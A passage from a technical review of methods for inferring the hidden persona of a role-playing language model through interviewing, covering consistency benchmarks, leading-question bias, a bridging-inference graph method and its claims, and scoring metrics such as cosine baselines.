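| Humans | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
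| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

No group matched the humans on the three scores combined. Consistent LLM rarely contradicted itself, but only 20% of its answers were substantive. Character.ai made many checkable claims but often changed basic facts about itself. External scores were low even for the humans, because a web search can't confirm most personal memories.

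PICON measures whether a persona stays consistent, not who the persona is. Its main lesson for an interrogator comes from a smaller test, in which the researchers questioned one persona from each group about a single subject for a whole interview. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64, depending on the subject. Some targets stopped giving useful answers, and others contradicted themselves, apparently because they were inventing details missing from their profiles. Eight personas are too few for firm conclusions, but the test shows a clear risk for persona inference. If the interrogator presses the village teacher for the name of its university, it may get a confident answer that matches nothing in the answer key.

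Repeating a question in a new conversation might help separate assigned details from invented ones. Kim and colleagues repeated their opening questions this way, and the share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92% across the groups. An answer that changes between conversations is unlikely to come from the prompt, but one that stays the same may still be the base model's default.

### Difficulty and the number of hidden attributes

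Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested something close to persona inference in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* One model played a user with hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and another had to discover them by asking questions. Success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. The questioners were four small, now outdated models, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute figures.

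More hidden preferences generally made the task harder, partly because the final answer had to satisfy all of them to count as a success. A questioner with an independent 80% chance of satisfying each of three preferences would satisfy all three only 51% of the time. The topic mattered at least as much. With three preferences, every model succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping.

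These success rates also overstate how well a questioner would do with a single final guess. The questioner proposed an answer after every question and a judge checked it, so it had up to ten attempts. The conversation ended as soon as an answer passed.

The researchers also had the models play Twenty Questions, in which the hidden item was an animal, fruit, landmark, sport or type of weather. Success dropped sharply when the questioner did not know which category to search. A persona interrogator that hasn't seen the schema has a similar disadvantage. The drop was smaller for animals because most models opened by asking something like whether the item was alive, which ruled out most alternatives.

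Broad opening questions helped with preferences too. In one example, a user looking for restaurants in Mumbai had a hidden preference for avoiding spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and found the preference on the third turn. Qwen2.5-7B used its second, third and fourth questions to ask about regional cooking, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth.

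### Questions that plant answers

A leading question can also prompt the target to agree when the suggestion is false. Suppose the interrogator asks, "You teach, don't you?" and a teacher would agree 95% of the time. If people in the other nine occupations would agree 5% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability of "teacher" from 10% to 68%. But if an accommodating target would agree half the time in any of those nine occupations, the same "yes" raises it to only 17%. An interrogator that doesn't allow for this will be far too confident.

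The danger is probably greatest for attributes that the prompt leaves open. If the prompt doesn't mention a family, the target may adopt whatever family the question implies and describe it consistently from then on. The transcript will then contain good evidence for an attribute the experimenter never assigned.

Several experiments suggest that models take on characteristics from their context, although none used an interrogator looking for a hidden persona. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. These questions changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. On the conformity task, the models' behaviour after such questions had no overall correlation with their behaviour in a fresh conversation (−0.02), and for one model the correlation was −0.96.

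Models can also pick up the role of whoever they are talking to. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents and found that some agents dropped their assigned role and mirrored their partner. This happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. It began as conversations passed about seven turns per agent. The interrogator should therefore say little about itself. In Tang and colleagues' toy example of aimless chat, the interrogator mentions that it teaches at a high school. The target asks which grade, and the conversation shifts to the interrogator's persona instead of the target's.

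Weaker evidence suggests that the cue doesn't have to be obvious. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) collected yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions from models with a well-behaved or badly behaved persona. Placing those answers in a new conversation shifted the next model's preferences between safe and unsafe advice, usually towards the original persona. The study covers two small models and measures the shift in the probabilities they assign to prepared answers, so it doesn't show that their visible replies would change. The forum LessWrong also rejected the post about the study for quality reasons.

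The form of a question can bias the answer even without a leading assumption. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models classification questions about legal texts, either as a choice between two labels or as a yes-or-no question about one of them. In English, the yes-or-no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. If personas respond in the same way, "Do you live in the countryside?" will get too many "no" answers, and some rural personas will be mistaken for urban ones. "What can you see from your window?" avoids this bias and may reveal more.

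When a leading question is hard to avoid, the interrogator can test it by asking opposite versions in separate conversations. If the target agrees in one that it lives in a town and in the other that it lives in a village, the interrogator has learned nothing about where it lives.

### Planning the interview

There is no established number of turns. Yang and colleagues use three to five. Tang and colleagues use eight, which was enough to recover about 60% of a persona's facts in five guesses. For a schema with eight attributes, eight to ten questions seems a reasonable starting point. Longer interviews give the target more time to drift towards the interrogator's own role, and Kim and colleagues saw slight declines in internal and retest consistency as their interviews grew longer. The best way to choose a number is to run a pilot in which the interrogator records a guess after every turn,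 and see where accuracy levels off.

If accuracy is still rising after ten turns, several short conversations may work better than one long one. The interrogator can carry its notes from one conversation to the next, while the target starts fresh each time. A planted answer then affects only the conversation where it arose.

The interrogator should ask at least one question about every part of the schema before following up on any part. Otherwise it may miss an attribute, as it missed the village teacher's degree. One open question can cover several attributes. For example, asking the target to describe an ordinary Saturday may reveal its family, location and hobbies, and every reply shows its communication style. An interrogator that hasn't seen the schema could start from Tang and colleagues' 11 topics, but it should add education and situations that bring out temperament.

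Fixed questions make targets easier to compare, and the experimenter can check them for leading wording in advance. Adaptive questions let the interrogator focus on what it is still unsure about. Tang and colleagues' results favour adaptive questions over random topics, but they did not test their policy against a carefully chosen fixed list, which might have done nearly as well. A sensible compromise is to start with a fixed set of broad questions and use the remaining turns for adaptive follow-ups, much as PICON does. Comparing this with the same number of turns using only fixed questions would show whether the adaptive ones were worth the extra effort.

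## Turning the transcript into a persona description

After the interview, the interrogator has to turn the target's replies into a guess about each attribute. The simplest way is to give a language model the transcript and ask it to describe the persona. Yang and colleagues compared this method with two more elaborate ones, which add word counts or a graph of implied connections.

### Reading the transcript directly

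A prompt for direct reading needs to specify the form of the answer, what counts as evidence, and what the model should do when there is no evidence. An experimenter could adapt prompts from two papers, though these are about inferring facts from conversations with users rather than with persona-playing models.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which studies chatbots that remember their users, gives the model summaries of past conversations and a list of 24 items, each with its own candidate values. The model must pick the most likely value for each item, or answer "undetermined" if it has no basis for choosing. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instead asks the model to list every lasting attribute it can find, with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. A confidence of 0.9 or more is for attributes that the user stated or made very clear, 0.6 to 0.89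 is for clear or repeated hints, and anything below 0.3 is speculation.

The two forms combine well. For the village teacher's three replies about the late bus, the spare lesson and the walk by the river, a model might return something like this:

| Attribute | Value | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | teacher | eleven children of four ages in one room | 0.85 |
| Location | rural | one room for all ages, walk along the river | 0.7 |
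| Hobby | birdwatching | took binoculars on the walk | 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | high | keeps a second lesson ready | 0.6 |
| Extraversion | low | prefers to walk alone | 0.5 |
| Education | undetermined | none | – |

The evidence column lets the experimenter check whether the model based an answer on the transcript or on a stereotype. If the model had listed a bachelor's degree because "teachers usually have one", the answer would be right, but inferred from the occupation rather than from anything the target said about its education.

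If the model can't answer "undetermined", it has to pick one of four degrees, and a random pick would be right a quarter of the time. But when "undetermined" is allowed, a model that uses it may score lower than one that guesses and is sometimes right by luck. Asking for both an answer that may be "undetermined" and a forced best guess avoids having to choose between the two formats. The confidence figures are only the model's own estimates, so they also need checking. If they are accurate, about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 will be correct.

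The open-form prompt tells the model to treat only the user's messages as evidence. The equivalent rule here is to treat only the target's messages as evidence, so that the interrogator's assumptions don't end up in the profile. The model still has to see the questions, because a reply such as "Yes, for twelve years" means nothing without them. The rule doesn't help if a leading question has already drawn a false answer from the target.

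Direct reading can also mistake a chatbot's usual style for a personality. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) prompted one agent to be an introvert and another to be an extrovert, then had a judge model read their answers. The judge labelled both agents introverts. Its most common reason was that the answers contained detailed explanations, followed by reasons such as "written communication" and "analytical". Most chatbots write detailed explanations, so these features are weak evidence of the persona. If the interrogator knows the target's base model, it could ask that model the same questions without a persona and compare the answers.

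A judge may get a trait wrong because the target didn't express it consistently. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) used judge models to infer agents' assigned traits from their dialogue, and concluded that it is still hard to get language models to interact with a stable personality.

Some transcripts contain little evidence about temperament. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), which used interviews with people, found that models struggled to infer some traits from neutral language, for instance when nobody mentioned stress or expressed emotion. The models' ratings were often within one point of the participants' own on a five-point scale. That is an easy standard to meet, because a model that always answered 3 would meet it unless the participant's rating was 1 or 5.

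### Adding word frequencies

Yang and colleagues' second method also uses word frequencies in the dialogue. The idea is that people with different jobs and interests talk about different things, so words that the target uses unusually often are clues to its persona.

How often the target uses a word relative to other speakers is more informative than a raw count, because the most frequent word in almost any English transcript is "the". Suppose the village teacher's replies total 400 words and include "children" four times, a rate of 1%. If the word makes up 0.05% of ordinary conversation, the target uses it 20 times as often as usual.

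In a short interview, though, the most revealing words may appear only once. The village teacher mentions binoculars a single time, which could easily be chance. Word counts also don't show who did what. A target that says "My sister teaches, but I could never spend all day with children" will score highly on words associated with teaching. A language model reading the sentence would understand that the speaker is not a teacher, so word counts may add little to what it can already work out. Trained text classifiers can make better use of counts, but they need labelled examples.

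### Bridging inference

The third method borrows an idea from linguistics called bridging inference, in which a listener supplies a connection that the speaker left unstated. *GUMBridge* (Levine and Zeldes, 2025) gives the example "There is a house. The door is red." A listener infers that the door belongs to the house.

The connection can also be to an event. Irmer (2009), in *Bridging Reference to Eventualities*, discusses an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "John was murdered yesterday. The knife lay nearby." Most people assume that the killer used the knife. In a simplified version of Irmer's notation, the phrase "the knife" starts out as

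knife(k) ∧ B(a, k), with B = ? and a = ?

This means that k is a knife that has some relation B to something mentioned earlier, a. The listener has to work out a and B. Here a is the murder, e, and B is the relation between an event and its instrument, which gives instrument(e, k).

The listener needs general knowledge to do this. Irmer looked for it in FrameNet, a database of typical situations and the roles in them. Its entry for killing includes a killer, a victim and an instrument. From this we can tell that a knife could be the instrument, as could a lamp or a pair of hands, but not that this knife was. A bridging inference is therefore a plausible guess that later sentences may contradict.

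Someone who mentions chalk, a spelling test and a late bus may never say "school" or "teacher", but a listener can connect all three to a school day. Unstated connections like this might also reveal what a target's replies have in common, which would help in inferring its persona.

### The persona-discovering agent

Yang and colleagues built their interrogator, the persona-discovering agent, around this idea. It works in five steps:

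1. Interview the target for three to five turns, choosing questions in light of its earlier replies.
2. Find pairs of things in the dialogue that have an unstated connection, and label each connection with one of seven types.
3. Turn the results into a graph, in which each thing is a point, or node, and each connection is an arrow between two nodes.
4. Calculate how well connected each node is.
5. Use the graph, and especially its best-connected nodes, to predict the persona's social role, personality, background and interests.

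The seven types come from Irmer's work, also published as the book *Bridging Inferences* (Irmer, 2011). They include part–whole (a door and its house), instrument–event (a knife and a murder) and cause–effect. Yang and colleagues leave out the agent of an event, although Irmer lists agents among the roles that a bridging inference can identify. The omission is surprising because linking a lesson to the person teaching it would be especially useful for inferring an occupation.

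The measure in the fourth step is normalised degree centrality:

C(v) = deg(v) / (n − 1)

Here deg(v) is the number of connections node v has, and n is the number of nodes in the graph. Dividing by n − 1, the number of other nodes, makes graphs of different sizes easier to compare. A node connected once to every other node scores 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the interrogator asks the village teacher about its day, and it replies:

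"The bus came forty minutes late. The lesson started with only four children. The chalk ran out before the spelling test. At four I went to watch the herons. The binoculars were still in my coat from Sunday."

A model might find four unstated connections in these five sentences:

| Connection | Type | What the listener assumes |
|---|---|---|
| late bus → few children | cause–effect | The missing children were on the bus |
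| chalk → lesson | instrument–event | Somebody was using the chalk to teach |
| spelling test → lesson | part–whole | The test was part of the lesson |
| binoculars → watching herons | instrument–event | The binoculars were for looking at the herons |

The graph has seven nodes. "Lesson" has two connections, so its centrality is 2/6 = 0.33. The other six nodes have one connection each and a centrality of 0.17.

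The best-connected node suggests that the target works in education, and the spelling test suggests a school teacher rather than a professor. Watching herons suggests an interest in birds, and "from Sunday" implies that this wasn't the first outing. The low turnout caused by one late bus is weak evidence of a rural school. The graph contains nothing about the target's own education and little about its temperament.

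The example also shows a weakness of the method. The late bus has the same centrality as watching herons, although the bus just happened to be late one morning and birdwatching is part of the persona. If the target added that the engine had overheated and a window was jammed, the bus would gain two connections. With nine nodes in the graph, the centrality of the bus would be 3/8 = 0.38 and that of the lesson would fall to 2/8 = 0.25, so an interrogator that relied on centrality alone might guess that the target drives a bus.

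Centrality therefore depends on the topic of conversation, which the interrogator partly controls. Asking "What was wrong with the bus?" would be enough to produce the misleading graph. This is another reason to cover several subjects before following up on any of them.

### Results

Yang and colleagues tested the three methods with six interrogator models and six targets. The targets were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-30B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-80B. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the inferred and assigned personas for each interrogator.

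| Interrogator | Direct reading | With word frequencies | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The graph method scored highest in all 36 pairings of interrogator and target. It beat word frequencies by at least 0.08 in every pairing except GPT-4o questioning Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the lead was 0.03. Word frequencies scored only about 0.02 higher than direct reading on average, and slightly lower on the three smaller targets when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the interrogator.

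These figures are not percentages of attributes guessed correctly, and wrong guesses can have high cosine similarities too.

The interrogator model wrote the questions, extracted the connections and made the prediction, so o1-mini could have scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it asked better questions, interpreted the answers better, or both. Yang and colleagues attribute o1-mini's lead to its reasoning ability, but it was the only model in the group designed mainly for reasoning.

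The results varied little across five runs, with a standard deviation below 0.03. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not that it would do equally well on other personas. The paper doesn't report how many personas the researchers used, so readers can't calculate how much the results might change with different ones.

Most errors involved the persona's background. In one example, a target said that it had moved many times, and the interrogator inferred that it lived abroad, when the relevant attribute was that it lived alone. The interrogator had used a clue about family status to fill in location. The paper doesn't give separate scores for individual attributes, so it is unclear how much worse the interrogator did on background.

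### Checking the claims

Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its table. Yang and colleagues report that the graph method beat word frequencies by up to 0.15, but the largest difference in the table is 0.13, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet questioning Llama 3.1 70B. Differences are larger only when the graph method is compared with direct reading, where they reach 0.17.

They also conclude that the graph method's advantage grows with the size of the target. Averaging the table's results across all six interrogators gives the following:

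| Method | Three smaller targets | Three larger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| With word frequencies | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| With graph | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Before rounding, the graph method's lead over word frequencies is 0.098 for the smaller targets and 0.100 for the larger ones. Its lead over direct reading falls from 0.119 to 0.118. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers count as small. Without it, the lead over word frequencies would be 0.103 for the smaller targets, so that lead would shrink slightly with size instead of growing.

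Every interrogator did better on the larger targets than on the smaller ones when reading directly. This counts against the explanation Yang and colleagues suggest for the supposed trend, that larger models write in subtler ways that can hide clues from a direct reader. Larger targets may play their personas more fully, which would help all three methods.

The table also shows that, for four of the six interrogators, adding word frequencies raised the score by exactly 0.02 on all six targets. This is hard to explain, because results that vary between runs would not normally produce the same difference 24 times. Using the same transcripts for both methods would remove some of the variation, but probably not all of it. The individual scores would help show why the differences are identical.

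An earlier workshop version from 2025, *Beyond Surface Text*, probably reports the same results as the 2026 version. Its averages on the three smaller targets are 0.94 for the graph method, 0.87 for word frequencies and 0.80 for direct reading, which match GPT-4o's averages on those targets in the 2026 table. Another 2025 workshop abstract, *Discovering the Latent Persona of Large Language Models via Bridging Inference*, describes the same approach but gives no figures. No independent group appears to have replicated the work so far.

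### Whether the graph's structure matters

Yang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a persona is encoded in the structure of a conversation and not just in its words. But the experiment doesn't separate structure from words, because the graph's nodes are words and phrases from the conversation.

Suppose we replace "lesson" with "operation", "chalk" with "sutures" and "spelling test" with "final stitches" in the worked example. The sutures are still an instrument and the final stitches are still part of the event, so this part of the graph keeps the same shape, connection types and centralities. But the inferred occupation changes from teacher to surgeon. For occupations at least, most of the information seems to be in the words.

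Structure might matter more for temperament. A conscientious target, for instance, could explain the causes and consequences of its decisions more often, which would produce more cause–effect connections on any topic. Scoring each attribute separately would help test this. If the graph improved guesses about occupation as much as guesses about personality, the improvement would probably come more from careful reading than from discourse structure.

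The graph method also makes the interrogator read through the transcript an extra time and write down the important details before predicting anything, which could help even if the connections were useless. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with famous characters, GPT-4 became more accurate just by rating all the answers about a trait together, with no graph involved.

The results for o1-mini are some evidence against this explanation. Because o1-mini reasons at length before answering, it could already go over the transcript during direct reading. The graph still raised its average by about 0.12, roughly as much as for most other interrogators. But o1-mini may not have examined the evidence for every attribute on its own, and the extraction step could have made it more thorough.

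Another reason for doubt is that language models are not very good at finding bridging connections. *LLMBridge* (Levine and Zeldes, 2026) tested several models on texts in which people had marked the connections. The table shows results on the GUMBridge collection, which covers 24 kinds of English text. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

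| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Find expressions that depend on an unstated connection (F1) | 50.4 | 32.0 |
| Find both the expression and what it connects to (F1) | 30.7 | 12.2 |
| Choose what a given expression connects to (% correct) | 56.7 | 35.3 |

Only about 26% of the full connections Gemini 3.1 Pro reported matched the human annotations, and it found about 37% of those the annotators had marked. The annotators also disagreed with each other at times. Two who looked for the expressions independently agreed with an F1 of 62, and they chose the same connection 84% of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings.

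The models had particular trouble with the kinds of connection that a persona graph needs. The Gemini-based system was more likely to miss a connection when the two expressions were further apart, even within a window of 150 tokens. In an interview, related clues may be several replies apart. The system was also better at connecting parts to wholes, such as soil to a garden bed, than at looser associations, such as a wedding and its reception. Clues to a job or hobby are often connected in this looser way.

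These results come from a stricter task than the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Levine and Zeldes count a connection only if the reader needs the earlier expression to understand the later one, and they don't accept a plausible connection between the wrong pair of expressions. A persona graph can still be useful with some mistakes, because connecting the chalk to the spelling test instead of the lesson would still suggest a teacher. Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly older relative of the Llama model in the table, reached an average similarity of 0.90 in the persona experiment, but if many of its connections were wrong, the score may have come from something else.

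Even correct connections reflect the interrogator's knowledge as well as the target's behaviour. As Irmer explains, it is the listener who infers that the knife was the murder weapon. Similarly, when the village teacher mentions chalk and a lesson, the interrogator decides how they are related, and a different interrogator might draw a different graph from the same reply. Yang and colleagues describe their graphs as showing how the target organises meaning, but the graphs could equally show how the interrogator interprets the target's words. Comparing graphs that several interrogators draw from one transcript would show how much they depend on the interrogator.

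A better test of the structural claim would keep the transcripts and the predicting model the same, and change only what the model receives before making its prediction. The following comparisons would cover the main alternatives:

| Replace the graph with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Plain notes of the same length, written in an extra reading pass | Whether careful reading is enough |
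| The graph's words as a list, without connections | Whether the connections add anything |
| The same words with the connections rearranged at random | Whether the connections have to be correct |
| The same connections with each word replaced by "item 1", "item 2" and so on | Whether structure alone reveals the persona |

In each case, the model should make its prediction without access to the original transcript, since it could recover the missing information there. If plain notes worked as well as the graph, they would be preferable because they are simpler. The case for structure would be much stronger if rearranging the graph's connections substantially lowered the score and the graph still predicted some attributes better than chance with its words removed.

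Yang and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can run these comparisons without rebuilding the system. They would also need to report the number of personas and the embedding model behind the cosine scores, which the paper doesn't specify. Until someone does this, direct reading with quoted evidence is a sensible default, and plain notes are an easy addition to try before building a graph.

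## Scoring the guess against the true persona

The experimenter can score a guess in several ways, depending on its form, but no score means much until we know how well an interrogator would score without reading the conversation.

### Attributes from a fixed list

For a schema with K attributes, the simplest score is exact match:

accuracy = (number of correct attributes) / K

Someone who picks at random from n values is right 1/n of the time. For the eight attributes in Yang and colleagues' schema, random guessing has an average accuracy of

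(1/10 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) / 8 = 2.55 / 8 = 0.32

An interrogator that gets six of the eight right scores 0.75. The usual correction for chance is

corrected = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.63

A corrected score of 0 means performance no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a single persona, six correct answers are fairly good evidence of skill, since a random guesser would do that well only about 1.2% of the time.

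Chance accuracy is higher when some values are more common than others. If 80% of the personas live in a city, an interrogator that always answers "urban" is right 80% of the time, not 50%. The fairer baseline is therefore the accuracy from always guessing the most common value of each attribute among the personas in the experiment.

The average also gives every attribute equal weight, although some are harder to guess than others. An interrogator that misses only location and communication style gets 6 of 8, the same score as one that misses only occupation and the personality trait. But the first pair accounts for 2 of the schema's 14.4 bits, and the second for 5.6. Reporting each attribute separately avoids this problem. Exact match also gives no credit for near misses, such as "professor" for "teacher". An experimenter who wants to give partial credit should fix the rule before seeing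 any guesses.

### Free-text guesses

For a free description, the experimenter can split the guess and the true persona into separate facts and count the matches:

precision = (correct claims) / (all claims in the guess)

recall = (true facts found) / (all facts in the persona)

The guess about the village teacher made six claims and got five right, so precision and recall are both 83%. Suppose the interrogator had added that the target is married, is about forty, cooks well and drives an old car. Recall would stay at 83%, but precision would fall to 50%, because the prompt mentions none of these things. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.63 for the longer guess.

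If the interrogator ranks its guesses, the experimenter can measure precision at k, the share of the top k guesses that are correct. The maximum depends on how many facts the persona has. With three facts, precision at 5 can't exceed 60%, so the 53% that Tang and colleagues' question policy reached on personas of three to five facts is closer to the maximum than it appears.

The experimenter also needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded facts match. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) uses a model trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and counts either result as a match if the two facts belong to the same category. "Likes dogs" would therefore match "dislikes dogs". This suits the paper's task of identifying the facts a model should have about a character before it predicts a decision. In persona inference, however, the same rule would mark a guess as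 correct when it was the opposite of the truth, so only implication should count.

### Picking the persona out of a line-up

Another option is to mix the true persona with other personas, called distractors, and sort them by how well they fit the guess. If the true persona comes out in position r, the guess scores 1/r. The average over N targets is the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

*Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) used this score in the other direction, giving a search model a persona description and having it look for the matching conversation. On conversations between people from PersonaChat, MRR was almost perfect with few distractors and fell to about 0.3 with 1,000.

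An MRR of 0.3 would be poor with ten candidates, since ranking them at random gives an average of 0.29. With 1,001 candidates, random ranking gives about 0.007. The score also depends on how closely the wrong candidates resemble the right one. A guess as vague as "works with children" is enough to pick out a teacher from nine lawyers, which is why Occhipinti and colleagues chose wrong biographies that were similar to the right one.

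Bao and colleagues also warn against maximizing MRR, because a target that keeps saying "As a teacher, I..." is easy to match with its persona but doesn't talk like a person. They therefore score simulated conversations by how close their MRR is to that of human conversations. A simulator whose MRR is half or double the human figure at every pool size gets 0.5.

### Trait scales

When the persona has numerical trait scores, the natural measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the guessed score g and the true score t over m traits:

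MAE = (1/m) Σ |gᵢ − tᵢ|

The table applies it to the earlier example, a target with Big Five scores of 4, 5, 2, 4 and 2 on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Guess | Mean absolute error | Cosine similarity | Cosine after subtracting 3 from every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0.94 | undefined |
| 2, 1, 4, 2, 4 | 2.4 | 0.72 | −1.00 |

Guessing 3 for every trait takes no skill, yet it gets almost the same cosine similarity as the best guess. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale first makes cosine similarity much more useful, because ratings above and below the midpoint then have opposite signs.

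With many targets, the experimenter can also correlate the guessed and true scores for each trait. Correlation shows whether the interrogator puts the targets in the right order, but constant errors don't affect it. If the interrogator rates every target one point too extraverted, the correlation is still perfect.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* shows why both measures are needed. The paper compared scores from chatbot conversations with questionnaire scores for 33 people. Extraversion had the highest correlation of the five traits, 0.58, but its average score differed significantly between the two methods. The averages for openness and neuroticism did not differ significantly, which the paper describes as equivalence. However, a chatbot that gave everyone the group's average questionnaire score would pass the same test without detecting any differences between people.

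### Why cosine similarity starts high

Here are two invented personas that differ in all eight attributes of the schema:

- "You work as a teacher and have a bachelor's degree. Your strongest trait is conscientiousness. You live in rural surroundings and are single. You enjoy reading, you value family most, and your style is direct."
- "You work as a lawyer and have a master's degree. Your strongest trait is openness. You live in urban surroundings and are married. You enjoy gaming, you value integrity most, and your style is emotional."

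Each description has 35 words, and 27 of them come from the shared template. The cosine similarity between the two descriptions' word counts is 51/59 = 0.86. A guess with six of the eight attributes right would score 57/59 = 0.97. Scores therefore range only from 0.86 for a completely wrong guess to 1 for a perfect one.

An embedding model would give different scores, but they would still partly reflect the fact that the guess and the true persona describe a person's job, education, home and hobbies in the same order.

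Many embedding models place all texts in a narrow region of the embedding space, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosine scores from six models with human ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 under one model and 0.19 under another.

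The choice of embedding model can change a result even when the guesses stay the same. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's outputs. Its reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 90.1% with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2% with another. High similarity also doesn't mean that the texts are the same. One method in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 but recovered only 4% of prompts exactly. Some of the rest may have been good paraphrases, but we can't tell how many from the cosine alone.

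Several papers give figures for texts that should not match. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared the histories of different users in a news dataset, where each history is a set of articles. *Measure what Matters* (2025) compared personas that a language model had written. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (Amin, Salminen and Jansen, 2026) compared five personas based on posts by AI agents. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to Reddit questions with people's replies to different questions.

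| Source | Texts compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Romanova and colleagues | Histories of two similar users | 0.90 |
| Romanova and colleagues | Histories of two users paired at random | 0.83 |
| *Measure what Matters* | Different generated personas | 0.59 |
| Amin and colleagues | Different AI-agent personas | 0.37 |
| Krishnappa and colleagues | Answers and replies to different questions | 0.05 |

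The baseline depends on the template, the embedding model and the variety of personas. The figures range from 0.05 to 0.90, so each experimenter has to measure their own baseline instead of using one from another study.

Cosine similarity can also give a high score to a guess that gets the topic right but the attitude wrong. Amin and colleagues point out that the description of a cautious persona will be similar to posts that discuss caution at length, even if the posts argue against it. Similarly, "loves working with children" and "can't stand working with children" may score as similar.

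### The shuffled-persona baseline

To measure the baseline, the experimenter compares each guess with the true personas of all the other targets:

baseline = average of cos(gᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here gᵢ is the guess about target i and pⱼ is the true persona of target j. Using the interrogator's real guesses keeps their length, format and recurring phrases the same, so the only difference is whether the guess was made about the target with that persona.

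Suppose the guesses have an average cosine of 0.90 with the right personas and 0.75 with the wrong ones. The second figure is invented. The correction for chance then gives

(0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.60

*BERTScore* (2019), which introduced a widely used measure of text similarity, corrects its scores with the same formula, using a baseline from a million pairs of random sentences. The correction can matter a lot. In Krishnappa and colleagues' results, five models had raw BERTScores of 85.3% to 86.6%, only 1.1 to 2.4 points above the 84.2% for answers to the wrong question.

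Yang and colleagues report averages of 0.90 to 0.98 for their graph method but no shuffled baseline. Correcting for a baseline of 0.40 would reduce their lowest average from 0.90 to 0.83, while correcting for a baseline of 0.85 would reduce it to 0.33. The missing baseline matters less when comparing methods on the same personas, because the baseline should be similar for every method, though it could differ if one method writes longer guesses or follows the template more closely.

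The corrected score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the attributes are right, and it isn't comparable with the 0.63 for exact match. The formula assumes that a perfect guess would score 1, but a correct guess in different words would score less. The experimenter can estimate a realistic maximum by paraphrasing the true personas and scoring the paraphrases against the originals. If the paraphrases averaged 0.95, the corrected score would be (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.75.

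Random shuffling can be too easy a comparison. Romanova and colleagues trained a model to categorise news articles with the help of a user's history. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, a similar user's by 3.6, and an artificial one matched on topics and wording by 0.9. Most of the apparent advantage of having the right user's history came from its topics.

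The equivalent for personas is to compare each guess with a different target that has the same occupation. If those pairs averaged 0.85 in the invented example, the corrected score would fall from 0.60 to 0.33, which would mean the interrogator had identified the job but little else about the persona.

A score that beats the baseline may still not show which interrogator is best. In Krishnappa and colleagues' experiment, cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones better than any other automatic measure, but the five models' average scores were all between 28.6% and 29.2%. The models may have been equally good, or the measure may have missed differences between them.

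### Ratings from a judge model

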